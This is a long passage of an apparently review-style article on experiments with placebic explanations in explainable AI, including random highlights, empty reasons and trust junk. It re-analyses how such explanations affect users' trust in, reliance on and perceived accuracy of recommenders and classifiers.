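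The second half of that sentence, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", is empty. The first half is a claim about the consequences of the choice, and it answers the question the scenario raised. Users therefore learn something about the meal, but the whole sentence still meets Eiband and colleagues' standard for a placebo because users learn nothing new from it about how the algorithm works.

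The participants' reasons suggest that they used this information. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Three others knew that the algorithm promised a better result with the salad but did not want to override her preferences. The remaining three thought the information was insufficient to justify overriding them. So seven of the ten gave reasons that echoed a claim the no-explanation group never saw.

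In the copier study, all three groups heard the same request, and only the words after "because" varied. To match that design, the app would have had to tell all three groups that the salad gave the best result, then give one group an empty reason and another an informative one. As it stands, the difference between 0 and 4 combines the effects of an empty reason and an unsupported claim, and the claim alone could account for it.

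The claim explains the trust ratings less well. If it had raised them, its effect should have been clearest on the statement about achieving one's goals. But of the five statements about trust, the placebic group's lead over the no-explanation group was smallest on that one, 6 against 4. An empty reason may therefore have raised the ratings even if it did not persuade people to choose the salad.

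Four people in the genuine group chose the salad, the same number as in the other group, but the two groups reasoned differently. In the genuine group, those who chose the salad cited the system's high certainty. Five others noticed the high certainty but decided that the difference from the alternatives was too small to justify ignoring the mother's tastes, and one person gave no reason. So the group used the extra information, and some used it to reject the recommendation.

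### An exercise recommender for teenagers

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (2022), tested a placebo that made no such claim. The researchers, at KU Leuven in Belgium, used a working recommender on Wiski, a platform with more than 1,000 multiple-choice mathematics exercises. Wiski gives each student and each exercise a score that changes with every answer, like a chess rating. The recommender picked seven exercises slightly above the student's level, used similar students' records to estimate how many attempts each would take, and offered the three with the lowest estimates.

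The no-explanation group read only that Wiski recommended the exercise. The placebo group read that it did so "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The genuine-explanation group read that the exercise matched their level, along with an estimate of how many attempts they would need, and saw a chart of how many attempts their peers had needed. The placebo and no-explanation messages differed only by one empty clause, so comparing them isolates the effect of that clause. Any difference between the genuine explanation and the placebo is harder to interpret, because the genuine one was also longer and included a chart.

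Thirty-seven students aged 13 to 18 took part, 12 in the genuine group, 12 in the placebo group and 13 in the no-explanation group. They solved five exercises, saw their group's screen after each, and then answered 19 questions on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured three *trusting beliefs*: competence (whether Wiski can judge a student's level and suit exercises to it), benevolence (whether it wants the student to improve) and integrity (whether it is honest). They also asked whether students intended to return to Wiski, whether it gave enough explanation (perceived transparency) and, in a single question, whether they trusted it to recommend exercises. A combined score averaged trusting beliefs, intention to return and perceived transparency.

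The percentages below are the chance that a randomly picked student from the genuine group scored higher than one from the comparison group, so 50% means no difference. The p-values in brackets are one-sided:

| Measure | Genuine against none | Genuine against placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 72% (0.029) | 74% (0.023) |
| Benevolence | 72% (0.030) | 67% (0.074) |
| Integrity | 58% (0.261) | 69% (0.054) |
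| All trusting beliefs | 71% (0.038) | 73% (0.030) |
| Intention to return | 64% (0.109) | 63% (0.139) |
| Perceived transparency | 84% (0.002) | 71% (0.041) |
| Single trust question | 63% (0.137) | Not significant |
| Combined score | 76% (0.014) | 77% (0.013) |

The table gives no percentage for the comparison with the placebo on the single trust question because the published figures are inconsistent about which group scored higher. The difference is not significant either way.

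The genuine explanation scored higher than the placebo on competence, overall trusting beliefs, perceived transparency and the combined score. The competence result makes sense because students who saw the genuine explanation read that Wiski had compared their level with the exercise's, and the competence questions were about whether Wiski could do this. Here the explanation's content appears to have had the effect designers hope for.

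The evidence is still thin. A one-sided test looks for a difference in only one direction, which halves the p-value. With two-sided tests, only competence (p about 0.046) and the combined score (about 0.026) would still differ from the placebo at the 0.05 level, and neither p-value is corrected for the number of measures tested. The combined score is also a doubtful measure of trust, because a third of it comes from the question about whether Wiski explains its recommendations enough. Students who received a fuller explanation should say yes to that question whether or not they trust the platform. Answers to it were only weakly related to answers to the single trust question, with a rank correlation of 0.16 (on a scale from −1 to 1), compared with 0.68 for competence.

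The placebo did not significantly raise any rating compared with no explanation. In two-sided tests, the p-values were 0.099 for perceived transparency, 0.143 for integrity and above 0.69 for all other ratings. The placebo group had the lowest median of the three groups for competence and integrity. With a dozen students in each group, these results are compatible with the mere presence of an explanation having a moderate effect in either direction.

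The students' choices point the other way. After each exercise, they could take one of the three recommended exercises or choose from the full list. The no-explanation group accepted fewer recommendations than the genuine group (p = 0.007) and fewer than the placebo group (p = 0.039). These tests were also one-sided, and doubling the second p-value for a two-sided test gives about 0.08. The published test statistics fit groups of 9, 11 and 9 students, which suggests that the analysis of clicks left out eight of the 37.

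So an empty reason may have changed what students did without changing what they thought of the platform. Ooge and colleagues suggest that students who got no reason preferred to look for one. The full list labelled each exercise as easy, average or hard, and students may have treated these labels as a kind of explanation. The stakes were low, since a badly chosen exercise wastes a few minutes of a student's time.

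Students in the placebo group read the same sentence differently. Some complained that Wiski only told them the algorithm had calculated it. Another wrote that the algorithm recommended the exercise, "thus I trust the algorithm". Ooge and colleagues concluded that most of the placebo group had noticed the explanation was empty, a result the researchers found encouraging. But two students in the no-explanation group praised explanations they had not received, and one in the genuine group admitted to barely reading the explanation. With a dozen students in each group, a few careless answers like these can shift a median.

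### Why the two studies disagree

An empty reason raised ratings sharply in the nutrition app but not detectably on the mathematics platform. In both, more people followed the recommendation when it came with an empty reason, though neither difference was significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

Ooge and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small samples, the different settings or the different ways of measuring trust. The placebos also differed. People using the nutrition app read several different sentences, including reasons for handing over personal details and a claim that the recommendation was best. The students on Wiski read the same bare sentence after each of five exercises, and by the fifth time they had probably noticed that it explained nothing. The adults also saw the app only once, for 10 to 15 minutes including the questionnaire, whereas the students could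 judge each recommendation by trying the exercise. All three student groups rated their trust fairly high on the single question about it, and Ooge and colleagues suspect that the quality of the exercises and the look of the site mattered more than any explanation.

### A placebo as the standard baseline

Eiband and colleagues' argument for a placebic baseline holds as long as an empty explanation *might* have an effect, so it does not depend on the lunch result.

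Two later studies of school mathematics platforms lacked such a group. *Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation in a K-12 Math Recommender* (2022) reports an experiment with 281 students at a Japanese high school, in which explanations of a quiz's difficulty and expected learning gains raised the rate at which students clicked on recommendations. But because the experiment compared explanations only with no explanations, it cannot show whether students responded to the information about difficulty or would have clicked just as often on "the algorithm calculated this". The Wiski clicks make the second possibility worth taking seriously. Ooge's follow-up with 76 adolescents, *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), instead tested whether students trust a platform more when they can steer its recommendations. Showing them the impact of their steering raised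 trust significantly.

Ooge and colleagues also supported the placebo baseline because reactions to an empty sentence show how attentively participants read, how critical they are, and how much explanation different people need. Someone content with "the algorithm calculated this", for example, has little use for a histogram.

A placebo can itself change people's trust, however. If it irritates them, it lowers the placebic group's trust and makes the genuine explanation look better than it is. The low medians for integrity and competence on Wiski may be a sign of this. A placebo that contains a useful claim, as in the nutrition app, raises trust and makes the genuine explanation look worse than it is. Researchers therefore need a group that gets no explanation, to see whether the placebo raised or lowered trust. They also need to check, with people like their participants, that the placebo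 is uninformative.

The proposal has spread slowly. A later revision of *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, 2018) took up the idea. It found that most experiments compared an explanation with no explanation, and it supported using uninformative or even randomly generated explanations as a baseline, which could offset people's general tendency to favour explanations. In late 2025, Shymanski and colleagues still called placebic explanations "relatively underutilized" and wrote that very few studies used them for comparison.

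Eiband and colleagues had asked for large-scale research, and in 2025 and 2026 several teams ran bigger placebo-controlled experiments, including *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, on chess, and Lukassen and colleagues' work on energy forecasts. These used different tasks and placebos, so they do not repeat the lunch or mathematics experiment at a larger scale. The two small studies matter mainly for the questions and method they introduced. Neither can settle whether there is a presence effect or how large it is.

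### A placebo as a placeholder

Eiband and colleagues also suggested a practical use for empty explanations. A system that has no data yet on a new user cannot explain a personalised recommendation, so it could show a placebic explanation until it has collected enough information for a real one. Ooge and colleagues advised against this because an empty explanation may damage people's belief in the platform's integrity.

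Their evidence for the damage is weak, since the difference in integrity between the placebo and no-explanation groups could easily be due to chance. But the case for a placeholder is no stronger, as it rests on ten people's ratings of a mock app. A simpler option is for an app that has no data about a new user to tell her so and add that it is showing her what most beginners choose, which is a genuine explanation and as short as a placebo.

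### Explanations that soothe

A company can also use empty explanations to deceive people. Eiband and colleagues compared this use to *dark patterns*, interface designs that work against the user's interests, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. The comparison fits well with their fourth sentence, "You will reach the best result," because the claim serves the company and the app gave users no way to check it.

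It fits an empty sentence less well, because "the algorithm calculated this" is true. Any deception lies in the impression that the company has explained its decision. The questionnaire offers some evidence of this impression. Eight of the ten people in the placebic group felt that they had understood how the app processed the data, although they had learned almost nothing about it. Two people in the no-explanation group and six in the genuine group felt the same. Someone who wrongly believes that she understands a decision is less likely to question it, which is what Weller feared.

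A company may not even need to write an empty explanation. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* reports that believing an explanation is available can give people an illusory sense of understanding an algorithm, even if they never open it. The proposed reason is that the belief makes people feel empowered. The illusion can then lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A link labelled "How we decided" might therefore reassure some customers whatever the page contains.

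Banning empty explanations would not remove the problem, because a company can also mislead with accurate ones, as Weller pointed out. An output usually has many true explanations, and the company can choose the one that suits it best. A shop might truthfully tell a customer that it recommends a camera because people with similar tastes bought it, and leave out that the camera also earns the shop its highest margin.

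However, most of the students on Wiski recognized that the empty sentence explained nothing, so a company that relied on one could lose trust. Neither experiment tested people who had much to lose. The adults planned meals for a fictional mother, whereas Weller had in mind explanations for decisions such as credit approval and criminal sentencing. If the script theory is right, empty reasons should reassure people less when the stakes are high. Eiband and colleagues proposed testing this with high-risk decisions, such as those in medicine.

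## Randomly highlighted words in a test of fake hotel reviews

The nutrition app experiment could not show whether an empty explanation led people to better or worse decisions, because the salad the app recommended was neither right nor wrong. Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019) used a task with known answers, a working classifier and groups of 80 people, compared with ten in the nutrition app experiment. Its placebo was a set of randomly highlighted words.

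Participants read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or deceptive. The reviews came from a collection of 1,600 that Myle Ott and colleagues had compiled about 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, had made up the other half. Lai and Tan trained a classifier on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Participants who got no help were right 51.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

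Lai and Tan also recruited their participants on Mechanical Turk. In each group, 80 people judged 20 reviews each, for a total of 1,600 judgments. They started with three practice reviews, after which they saw the correct answers. Everyone earned a dollar plus two cents for each correct judgment. Someone who always agreed with the classifier could expect about 17 correct answers, and someone who guessed could expect about 10, so following the classifier earned roughly 15 cents more than guessing.

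### Highlights without a direction

The classifier was linear, which made it easy to explain. It gave every word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a review and labelled the review deceptive if the total was above a threshold. Words with positive weights counted towards "deceptive" and words with negative weights towards "genuine".

To make the genuine heatmap, Lai and Tan took the ten words in a review whose weights were largest in absolute value and shaded them blue, with darker shades for larger weights. Readers could see which words mattered most to the classifier, but not whether each word suggested that the review was real or fake. Lai and Tan left out the signs of the weights so that they could also test the highlights on people who did not see the classifier's verdict.

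Suppose a review contains "my" with a weight of +0.9, "Chicago" with +0.6, "floor" with −0.8 and "bathroom" with −0.5, and the threshold is zero. The total is +0.2, so the classifier labels the review deceptive. If all four signs are reversed, the total is −0.2 and the label changes to "genuine", but the heatmap looks the same. Even a reader who knew the signs could not always work out the label, because words outside the top ten also count toward the total.

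When shown without a verdict, these highlights made people slightly but significantly more accurate than the group with no help, though still far less accurate than the classifier. Lai and Tan suspect that much of this gain came from the practice reviews. One participant noticed that the deceptive practice review had many highlighted uses of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

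Lai and Tan's placebo group saw the classifier's verdict with words highlighted at random. Another group saw the verdict with the same number of genuine highlights. The screens were otherwise identical, including a colour scale from "Least Important" to "Most Important", so the random highlights misrepresented which words mattered to the classifier. People had little chance of noticing, because they could not do the task themselves. It is easier to see that a highlight on a photograph misses the object.

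### The presence effect and the content effect

Lai and Tan measured reliance by the agreement fraction, which they call trust. Someone who guessed and ignored the verdict would match it about half the time, so 50% corresponds to no reliance at all. The figures marked "about" in this table are calculated from the published ones:

| What people saw besides the review | Reliance | Accuracy | Correct verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed |
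| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict alone | about 65% | 61.9% | about 65% | about 58–66% |
| Verdict and random highlights | 73.4% | about 69% | about 74% | about 67% |
| Verdict and genuine highlights | 78.7% | 72.5% | about 79% | about 74% |
| Verdict and the statement that it is 87% accurate | about 79% | 74.6% | about 81% | about 66% |

The calculation uses the fact that there are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong verdict gives the right answer. If *c* is the share of correct verdicts that people followed and *w* the share of wrong ones, then

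reliance = 0.87*c* + 0.13*w*

accuracy = 0.87*c* + 0.13(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.13(2*w* − 1). With genuine highlights, reliance was 6.2 points higher than accuracy, which makes *w* about 74% and *c* about 79%.

The accuracy figure for random highlights comes from *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), which re-analysed Lai and Tan's data. It found that people with random highlights were 7 points more accurate than people who saw the verdict alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 10.

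For the verdict alone, an accuracy of 61.9% implies reliance of between about 64% and 66%. The 66% figure assumes that people followed correct and wrong verdicts equally often. Lai and Tan found that every group followed correct verdicts more often, but the difference was not significant for the verdict alone, so it was probably smaller than the significant difference of about 7 points in the random-highlight group (p = 0.015). A 7-point difference would put reliance at 64%. The figure in the last row assumes the same reliance as with genuine highlights, because Lai and Tan describe the two levels as similar.

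The presence effect on reliance was about 8 points, which Lai and Tan report was significant. The content effect was 5.3 points (p < 0.001). Random highlights therefore increased reliance about 60% as much as genuine highlights did. The presence effect on accuracy was about 7 points, and the content effect was about 3.5.

The p-value for the content effect is probably too small. It matches the result of a test that treats the 1,600 judgments in each group as independent, but they came from only 80 people. Some people follow a machine nearly every time and others rarely do, so 20 judgments by one person provide less evidence than 20 judgments by 20 people. If people's underlying rates of following the verdict varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the p-value would be about 0.05 for the content effect and still below 0.01 for the presence effect.

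Even with that correction, this experiment is much better evidence for a presence effect than the copier, nutrition app or mathematics platform studies. Its groups were several times larger, the two kinds of highlight looked alike, and Lai and Tan measured what people did instead of asking how they felt. But the highlights may have worked partly because people believed the false claim that the highlighted words were important, whereas the reason given in the copier study, "because I have to make copies", contains no such claim.

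### Why accuracy rose although the highlights taught nothing

It may seem odd that random marks could make people better at detecting fake reviews. They did so because the classifier was much better than the people using it. Suppose someone follows every verdict with the same probability *t*, whether or not it is correct. Then

accuracy = 0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*) = 0.13 + 0.74*t*

Each 10-point increase in reliance on the classifier adds 7.4 points of accuracy, even if the person has learned nothing about reviews. With random highlights, reliance rose by 8 points, which should add about 6 points of accuracy, and the measured gain was 7. With genuine highlights, reliance rose by about 14 points, which should add about 10, and the measured gain was 10.6. Greater willingness to follow the classifier accounts for nearly all of the improvement in both groups.

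The gain also depends on how good the classifier is. If it is right half the time, accuracy stays at 50% however much people rely on it, and if it is right 40% of the time, each additional 10 points of reliance lowers accuracy by 2 points. A designer who tested random highlights only on a good classifier would conclude that they help people decide, when the gain came from people relying more on the classifier.

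Guo and colleagues reach a related conclusion from decision theory. They prove that an explanation computed from the input and the verdict cannot help a perfectly rational person who already has both, since it adds no information about the right answer. If explanations help real people, they must do so by changing how people use the information they already have, which can mean noticing a clue in the review or giving the verdict more weight. Guo and colleagues measure an explanation's practical value by the gain in accuracy, which does not distinguish between the two. Random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points, nearly as much as the 8 points gained by showing people two similar reviews with their correct labels.

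One way to tell the two apart is to look at the cases where the classifier was wrong. Informative highlights should have a negative content effect there, but the genuine highlights did not. People followed about 74% of the wrong verdicts with genuine highlights and about 67% with random ones. Each figure rests on only about 210 judgments, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the genuine highlights helped people catch errors.

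Lai and Tan thought the advantage of genuine over random highlights showed that people can get useful information from the weights, beyond a placebo effect. This is possible, since the highlights alone helped slightly. But part of the advantage may have come from genuine highlights looking more plausible. A reader can imagine why a classifier would use "my" or "bathroom", whereas random highlights sometimes fall on "the".

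Participants' own reports in the exit survey don't settle the question, because Lai and Tan asked whether the "hints" had influenced their decisions, and "hints" included the verdict as well as the highlights. Among people who saw random highlights, those who found the hints useful were significantly more accurate than those who did not. The verdict presumably did help them, but a designer could easily read their answers as praise for the highlights.

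### Telling people that the classifier is no better than a coin

A statement of accuracy is usually informative. People who read that the classifier was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% for people who saw only the verdict. They also seem to have used the verdict more selectively than people who saw highlights. They followed correct verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones (p < 0.001), by about 15 percentage points if they relied on the verdict as much as the genuine-highlight group did.

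Lai and Tan then told other groups that the classifier's accuracy was about 70%, 60% or 50%, without changing its verdicts. Reliance fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell, and even the group told 50% relied on the classifier significantly more than people who saw the verdict with no statement of accuracy.

This result is stranger than the one for random highlights. With two possible answers, a classifier that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the statement gave people a reason to ignore the verdict. Lai and Tan point to research on numeracy, which finds that many people, including doctors, have trouble interpreting and acting on numbers. Some participants may have taken any figure as a sign that someone had tested the system. Others may have seen 50% as a middling score, as it would be on an exam where each question has many possible answers.

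When the statement added that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times", people relied on the classifier about 10% less than with the bare percentage (p < 0.001) and were about 7% less accurate (p = 0.003). The p-value for accuracy suggests that these are relative decreases, which would make the drop in accuracy about 5 percentage points. Neither reliance nor accuracy then differed significantly from its level with the verdict alone, though this does not show that the levels were the same. So the bare percentage raised reliance because many people apparently did not understand it, and they could use the information once they did.

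Later results on accuracy statements are mixed. In the second experiment of *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a follow-up study on tutorials for the same kind of task, neither an accuracy statement nor written guidelines significantly increased reliance. Participants did follow correct predictions significantly more often than wrong ones. Some liked the training but could not see why certain words counted as signs of deception. One wrote, "I could not understand why words were chosen for the reason".

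In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. Participants saw an imaginary AI model's verdict on each account and were told that the model was either 54% or 89% accurate. Those who were told 89% followed it more. This is in the same direction as Lai and Tan's result, but every participant saw an accuracy figure, so the study can't show whether stating 54% led to more or less reliance than giving no figure.

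Loconte and colleagues also excluded 52 participants who could not pick out the model's accuracy from six options after the task. This check makes sense in a study of how people use accuracy information, but it removed the people most likely to misuse such a figure. People who see "50%", forget it and vaguely remember that the system came with a number could produce Lai and Tan's result.

Extra numbers did not always increase reliance either. In the study by Loconte and colleagues, people departed from the model's verdict more often when its confidence was higher, especially if the verdict was that the writer had lied. The researchers suggest this is because people are reluctant to accuse someone and overestimate their own ability to detect lies. In Lai and Tan's exit survey, by contrast, about 40% of participants underestimated how many reviews they had judged correctly and only about 18%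 overestimated it. People who doubt their own judgment have more reason to rely on a model, whatever is shown with its verdict.

### Irrelevant details about law graduates

The closest later experiment to the random heatmap used tables and charts instead of highlighted text. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested "trust junk", explanatory material that raises trust without helping anyone assess the model. They built a deliberately unfair model that predicted Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

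The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to three groups, and each person judged eight candidates. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some information about where the model came from. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with others' and short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. All the information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

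People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two (p = 0.0025 for the difference among the three groups). They also accepted more of its errors, 89% against 75%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the first group. The second group's score of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either, so the accuracy statistics alone had no clear effect on trust. With only 27 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

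The result supports Lai and Tan's finding that irrelevant material can increase reliance, but it tests the presence effect less cleanly. The charts and profiles were irrelevant to how the model worked, but unlike random highlights, they could still help someone judge the candidate. A person who learns that three similar graduates passed has a reason to predict a pass, which is also what the model predicted for most people. The third group also had much more to read. No group saw an informative explanation, such as a statement that the model used only race and gender, so the content effect cannot be calculated.

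The extra material also made the model's unfairness harder to see. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Only three participants in the whole experiment partly identified the information the model relied on, and none identified it fully.

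## Highlights that users could see made no sense

The people who judged hotel reviews could hardly tell that some highlights were random, because they could not tell fake reviews from real ones. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, though, and can see that a box drawn around a patch of grass does not help. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) used the cat-and-dog task and found that meaningless highlights made people think worse of a classifier than no highlights did.

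### A box around the grass

The classifier did not exist. The researchers took 40 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, from a public collection and labeled each one so that the supposed system made either 2 mistakes (95% accuracy) or 12 (70%). Every student assigned to the same accuracy level saw the same record, so if their opinions of the system differed according to the highlights, the system's performance could not be the reason.

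Sixty students each took part in one laboratory session of about half an hour. The researchers divided them into six groups, one for each combination of accuracy and highlight type, and spread students with more and less knowledge of machine learning across the groups. A third of the students saw no highlights. Another third saw strong highlights, which were translucent red boxes over the eyes, ears, snout, tail or paws. The rest saw weak highlights, which were similar boxes over the background or indistinct patches of fur.

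Nourani and colleagues drew the boxes by hand because a real explanation method would have produced highlights of uneven quality. They asked 14 people, eight of whom knew something about machine learning, to rate on a five-point scale how well the highlighted areas distinguished the animal. A positive rating for a strong highlight or a negative one for a weak highlight counted as a match, and a neutral rating counted as a failure. If fewer than 80% of a picture's ratings matched, they dropped the picture or redrew its boxes and tested again. The final set had one strong and one weak version of each photograph.

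Few experiments check their placebos this carefully, but the check selected highlights that looked bad, not ones that carried no information. Lai and Tan's random highlights sometimes fell on a sensible word, whereas the weak boxes were chosen because they looked useless. The weak boxes also gave viewers some information, since someone who concludes from them that a classifier recognises dogs by the grass has reason to worry about the classifier. The experiment therefore shows how much harm an obviously poor explanation can do, and a blander placebo might do less.

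### Two measures of perceived accuracy

For each of the 40 photographs, the students said whether they agreed with the label. Those who saw highlights also rated how well the marked area explained the computer's answer. The students then saw 50 new photographs without labels or highlights and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. The share they expected it to get right is their *implicit* perceived accuracy. Finally, they estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage, which is their *explicit* perceived accuracy.

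Nourani and colleagues subtracted the accuracy that each student had actually observed. A student who watched the 70% system and put it at 80% would score +10. The table gives the results, where η² is the share of all the variation in these scores that a factor accounts for:

| | Implicit (50 predictions) | Explicit (one estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of highlight type | F(2, 54) = 12.29, p < 0.001, η² = 0.285 | F(2, 54) = 4.48, p < 0.05, η² = 0.130 |
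| Effect of the system's real accuracy | F(1, 54) = 7.51, p < 0.01, η² = 0.087 | F(1, 54) = 5.31, p < 0.05, η² = 0.077 |
| Weak highlights against none | Lower (p < 0.001) | Lower (p < 0.05) |
| Weak highlights against strong | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference reported |

Weak highlights made students underestimate the system on both measures, with no sign that the effect depended on whether the system was right 70% or 95% of the time. If the strong-highlight and no-highlight groups are assumed to have equal means, the η² values imply that the weak-highlight group was about 1.4 standard deviations lower on the predictions and about 0.9 lower on the direct estimate. These are large effects, but the estimates are imprecise because each group had only 20 students.

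The system's real accuracy mattered because students tended to overrate the 70% system and underrate the 95% one. This is partly because nobody can overestimate 95% by more than five points. Nourani and colleagues also suspect that some students thought researchers would not bother to test a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

Strong highlights did no better than none. The researchers found this somewhat reassuring, because they saw no sign that sensible-looking highlights make people overrate a system. But with 20 people in each group, a study can only show that two groups are equal to within about 0.9 standard deviations. Strong highlights also could not have helped much, because students without highlights already estimated the accuracy about correctly. They had just watched the system label 40 animals that they could recognise themselves.

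The presence effect was negative and the content effect was positive. They were similar in size, at least on the predictions, so comparing strong highlights with none would have hidden both.

Perceived accuracy is different from trust, and the students made no decisions in which they could rely on the system. Nourani and colleagues treat perceived accuracy as a stand-in for trust, citing *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), which tested whether a model's stated and observed accuracy change how much people trust it. People who think a system makes more mistakes will probably trust it less, but the cat and dog experiment did not test this.

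### When distrust is a mistake

Nourani and colleagues qualify their own result: a highlight that looks absurd to a person may still accurately show what the classifier used. This was true of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. If a classifier recognised dogs by the grass they stood on, the accurate highlight would be a box around the grass, not the snout.

Whether people are wrong to distrust such a classifier depends on where they plan to use it. If the new pictures are like the ones they have already watched it label, it is a mistake to trust its record less and mark it down from 95% because its highlights look strange. If the pictures come from somewhere else, a strange highlight is a useful warning, because a classifier that relies on grass will do badly on dogs photographed on sofas. The 50 new photographs came from the same collection as the first 40, so the students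 who expected more failures were too pessimistic, though anyone who believed the boxes showed what the classifier relied on had a reason to expect them.

The result also creates a bad incentive. If a company's classifier works well but its faithful highlights look odd, the experiment suggests that the company could improve users' opinion of the system by removing the highlights or replacing them with false ones on the animal's face. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), an evaluation of explanations for a system that recognises activities in videos, stresses that explanations must be truthful to the model to reflect how it reaches decisions. Nourani and colleagues hope that odd but faithful highlights can be kept. They propose testing whether people who understand more about how a model works can separate what makes sense to a human from what is true of the model, and so judge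 its accuracy better.

### Offensive tweets and four random words

The cat and dog classifier was imaginary, so its highlights could vary in plausibility but could not be faithful to anything. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Twente, used working classifiers and varied the fidelity of their highlights. It modelled its three groups on the copying-machine study and called the random highlights "placebic". *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) is a shorter account of the same experiment.

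Participants played a social media administrator at a company whose customers are aged 15 to 20. They marked 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive without help, then classified 15 "very similar" tweets with the help of an automatic system. The second set was actually the first in a new order, so the researchers could see which answers people changed. The researchers used only tweets on which every annotator had agreed, so the cases were clear. Of the 327 people who took part online, 286 finished the survey and passed an attention check, which left 30 to 38 in each of nine groups.

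The groups came from crossing three classifiers with three kinds of highlight. The first classifier was a neural network that labelled 97% of test tweets correctly. The second added up a weight for each word, and the researchers deliberately lowered its accuracy to 76% by rounding every weight to +1 or −1. They trained the third like the first but with all the labels reversed, so it was right only 3% of the time. In a set of 15 tweets, the first classifier made at most one mistake, the second made three or four, and the third made about 14.

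The highlights coloured four words per tweet, out of an average of 14 or 15, in red if the verdict was "offensive" and green if it was "not offensive". For the neural networks, a separate program picked the words that best predicted the network's verdict. For the 76% classifier, the researchers drew four of the words that had counted towards the verdict. For the low-fidelity highlights, they drew four words from the tweet at random.

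To check the fidelity, Papenmeier deleted everything except the four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. The classification stayed the same for 97% to 100% of the test tweets with the faithful highlights, and for 72% to 77% with random words. Chance alone would give a match about half the time, so the random highlights carried some information. Four random words out of 14 have a better than one-in-four chance of including the word that mattered most. For the 97% classifier, the random highlights reproduced between 53% and 93% of the classifications across the ten sets of tweets shown to participants. Some people in the random group therefore saw highlights nearly as informative as the faithful ones, which would make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true one.

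### What the highlights did to trust

Papenmeier expected the copying-machine pattern, with both kinds of explanation beating none. The table shows average self-reported trust on a scale from 1 to 5, based on a 19-item questionnaire:

| Classifier's accuracy | None | Random words | Faithful words | Presence effect | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.68 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
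| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| 3% | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.92 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

Highlights did not raise trust for any of the classifiers. The clearest result is for the 76% classifier, where highlighting random words lowered trust by 0.42 points, or nearly 0.9 standard deviations, and highlighting faithful words did not change it. A t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.001 for both the presence effect and the content effect. Both remain significant after the correction that Papenmeier and colleagues made for testing many pairs of groups.

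For the 97% classifier, faithful and random words lowered trust by the same amount. The same t-test gives p-values of about 0.01, which would be above the corrected threshold of 0.0056, so this result is less secure. The researchers explain the drop in trust as a mismatch of expectations. A system that shows only its verdicts, nearly all of them right, gives users nothing to disagree with. Once it also highlights words, users can find fault with its reasons, even when the highlights are faithful, because they rest on statistical patterns.

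The researchers suggest that the 76% classifier's mistakes made people more alert. Faithful highlights then hinted at what had gone wrong, while random ones disappointed them further. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and there is another possible explanation. The faithful highlights for the two classifiers came from different methods. By construction, every word faithfully highlighted for the 76% classifier counted towards its verdict, so these highlights may simply have looked more sensible than the neural network's. Either the difference in accuracy or the difference in how the highlights looked could explain why faithful highlights supported trust in one classifier but not the other.

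The random words also made people feel they understood the system less well. With the 76% classifier, people rated their understanding at an average of 2.9 out of 5 with random words, 3.7 with none and 3.8 with faithful ones. In the nutrition app, by contrast, empty sentences seemed to give people a false sense of understanding.

People gave the 3% accurate classifier low ratings whatever explanations it showed them. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that good explanations cannot fool people into trusting a bad classifier, but a classifier that is wrong on nearly every obvious case is an extreme test of this. Because there are only two possible answers, it is as predictable as the 97% accurate one, since reversing its verdict nearly always gives the right answer. People still rated it less predictable, at about 2 out of 5 compared with about 3. They seem to have judged the systems mainly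 by how often the verdicts agreed with their own.

### What people did

The researchers also tried to measure reliance by counting how often people who had labelled a tweet correctly in the first round switched to a wrong label after seeing the classifier's verdict. For the 97% classifier, the results went in the opposite direction from the ratings. People with faithful highlights were misled most often, in 29% of their opportunities, compared with 12% for random highlights and 4% for none.

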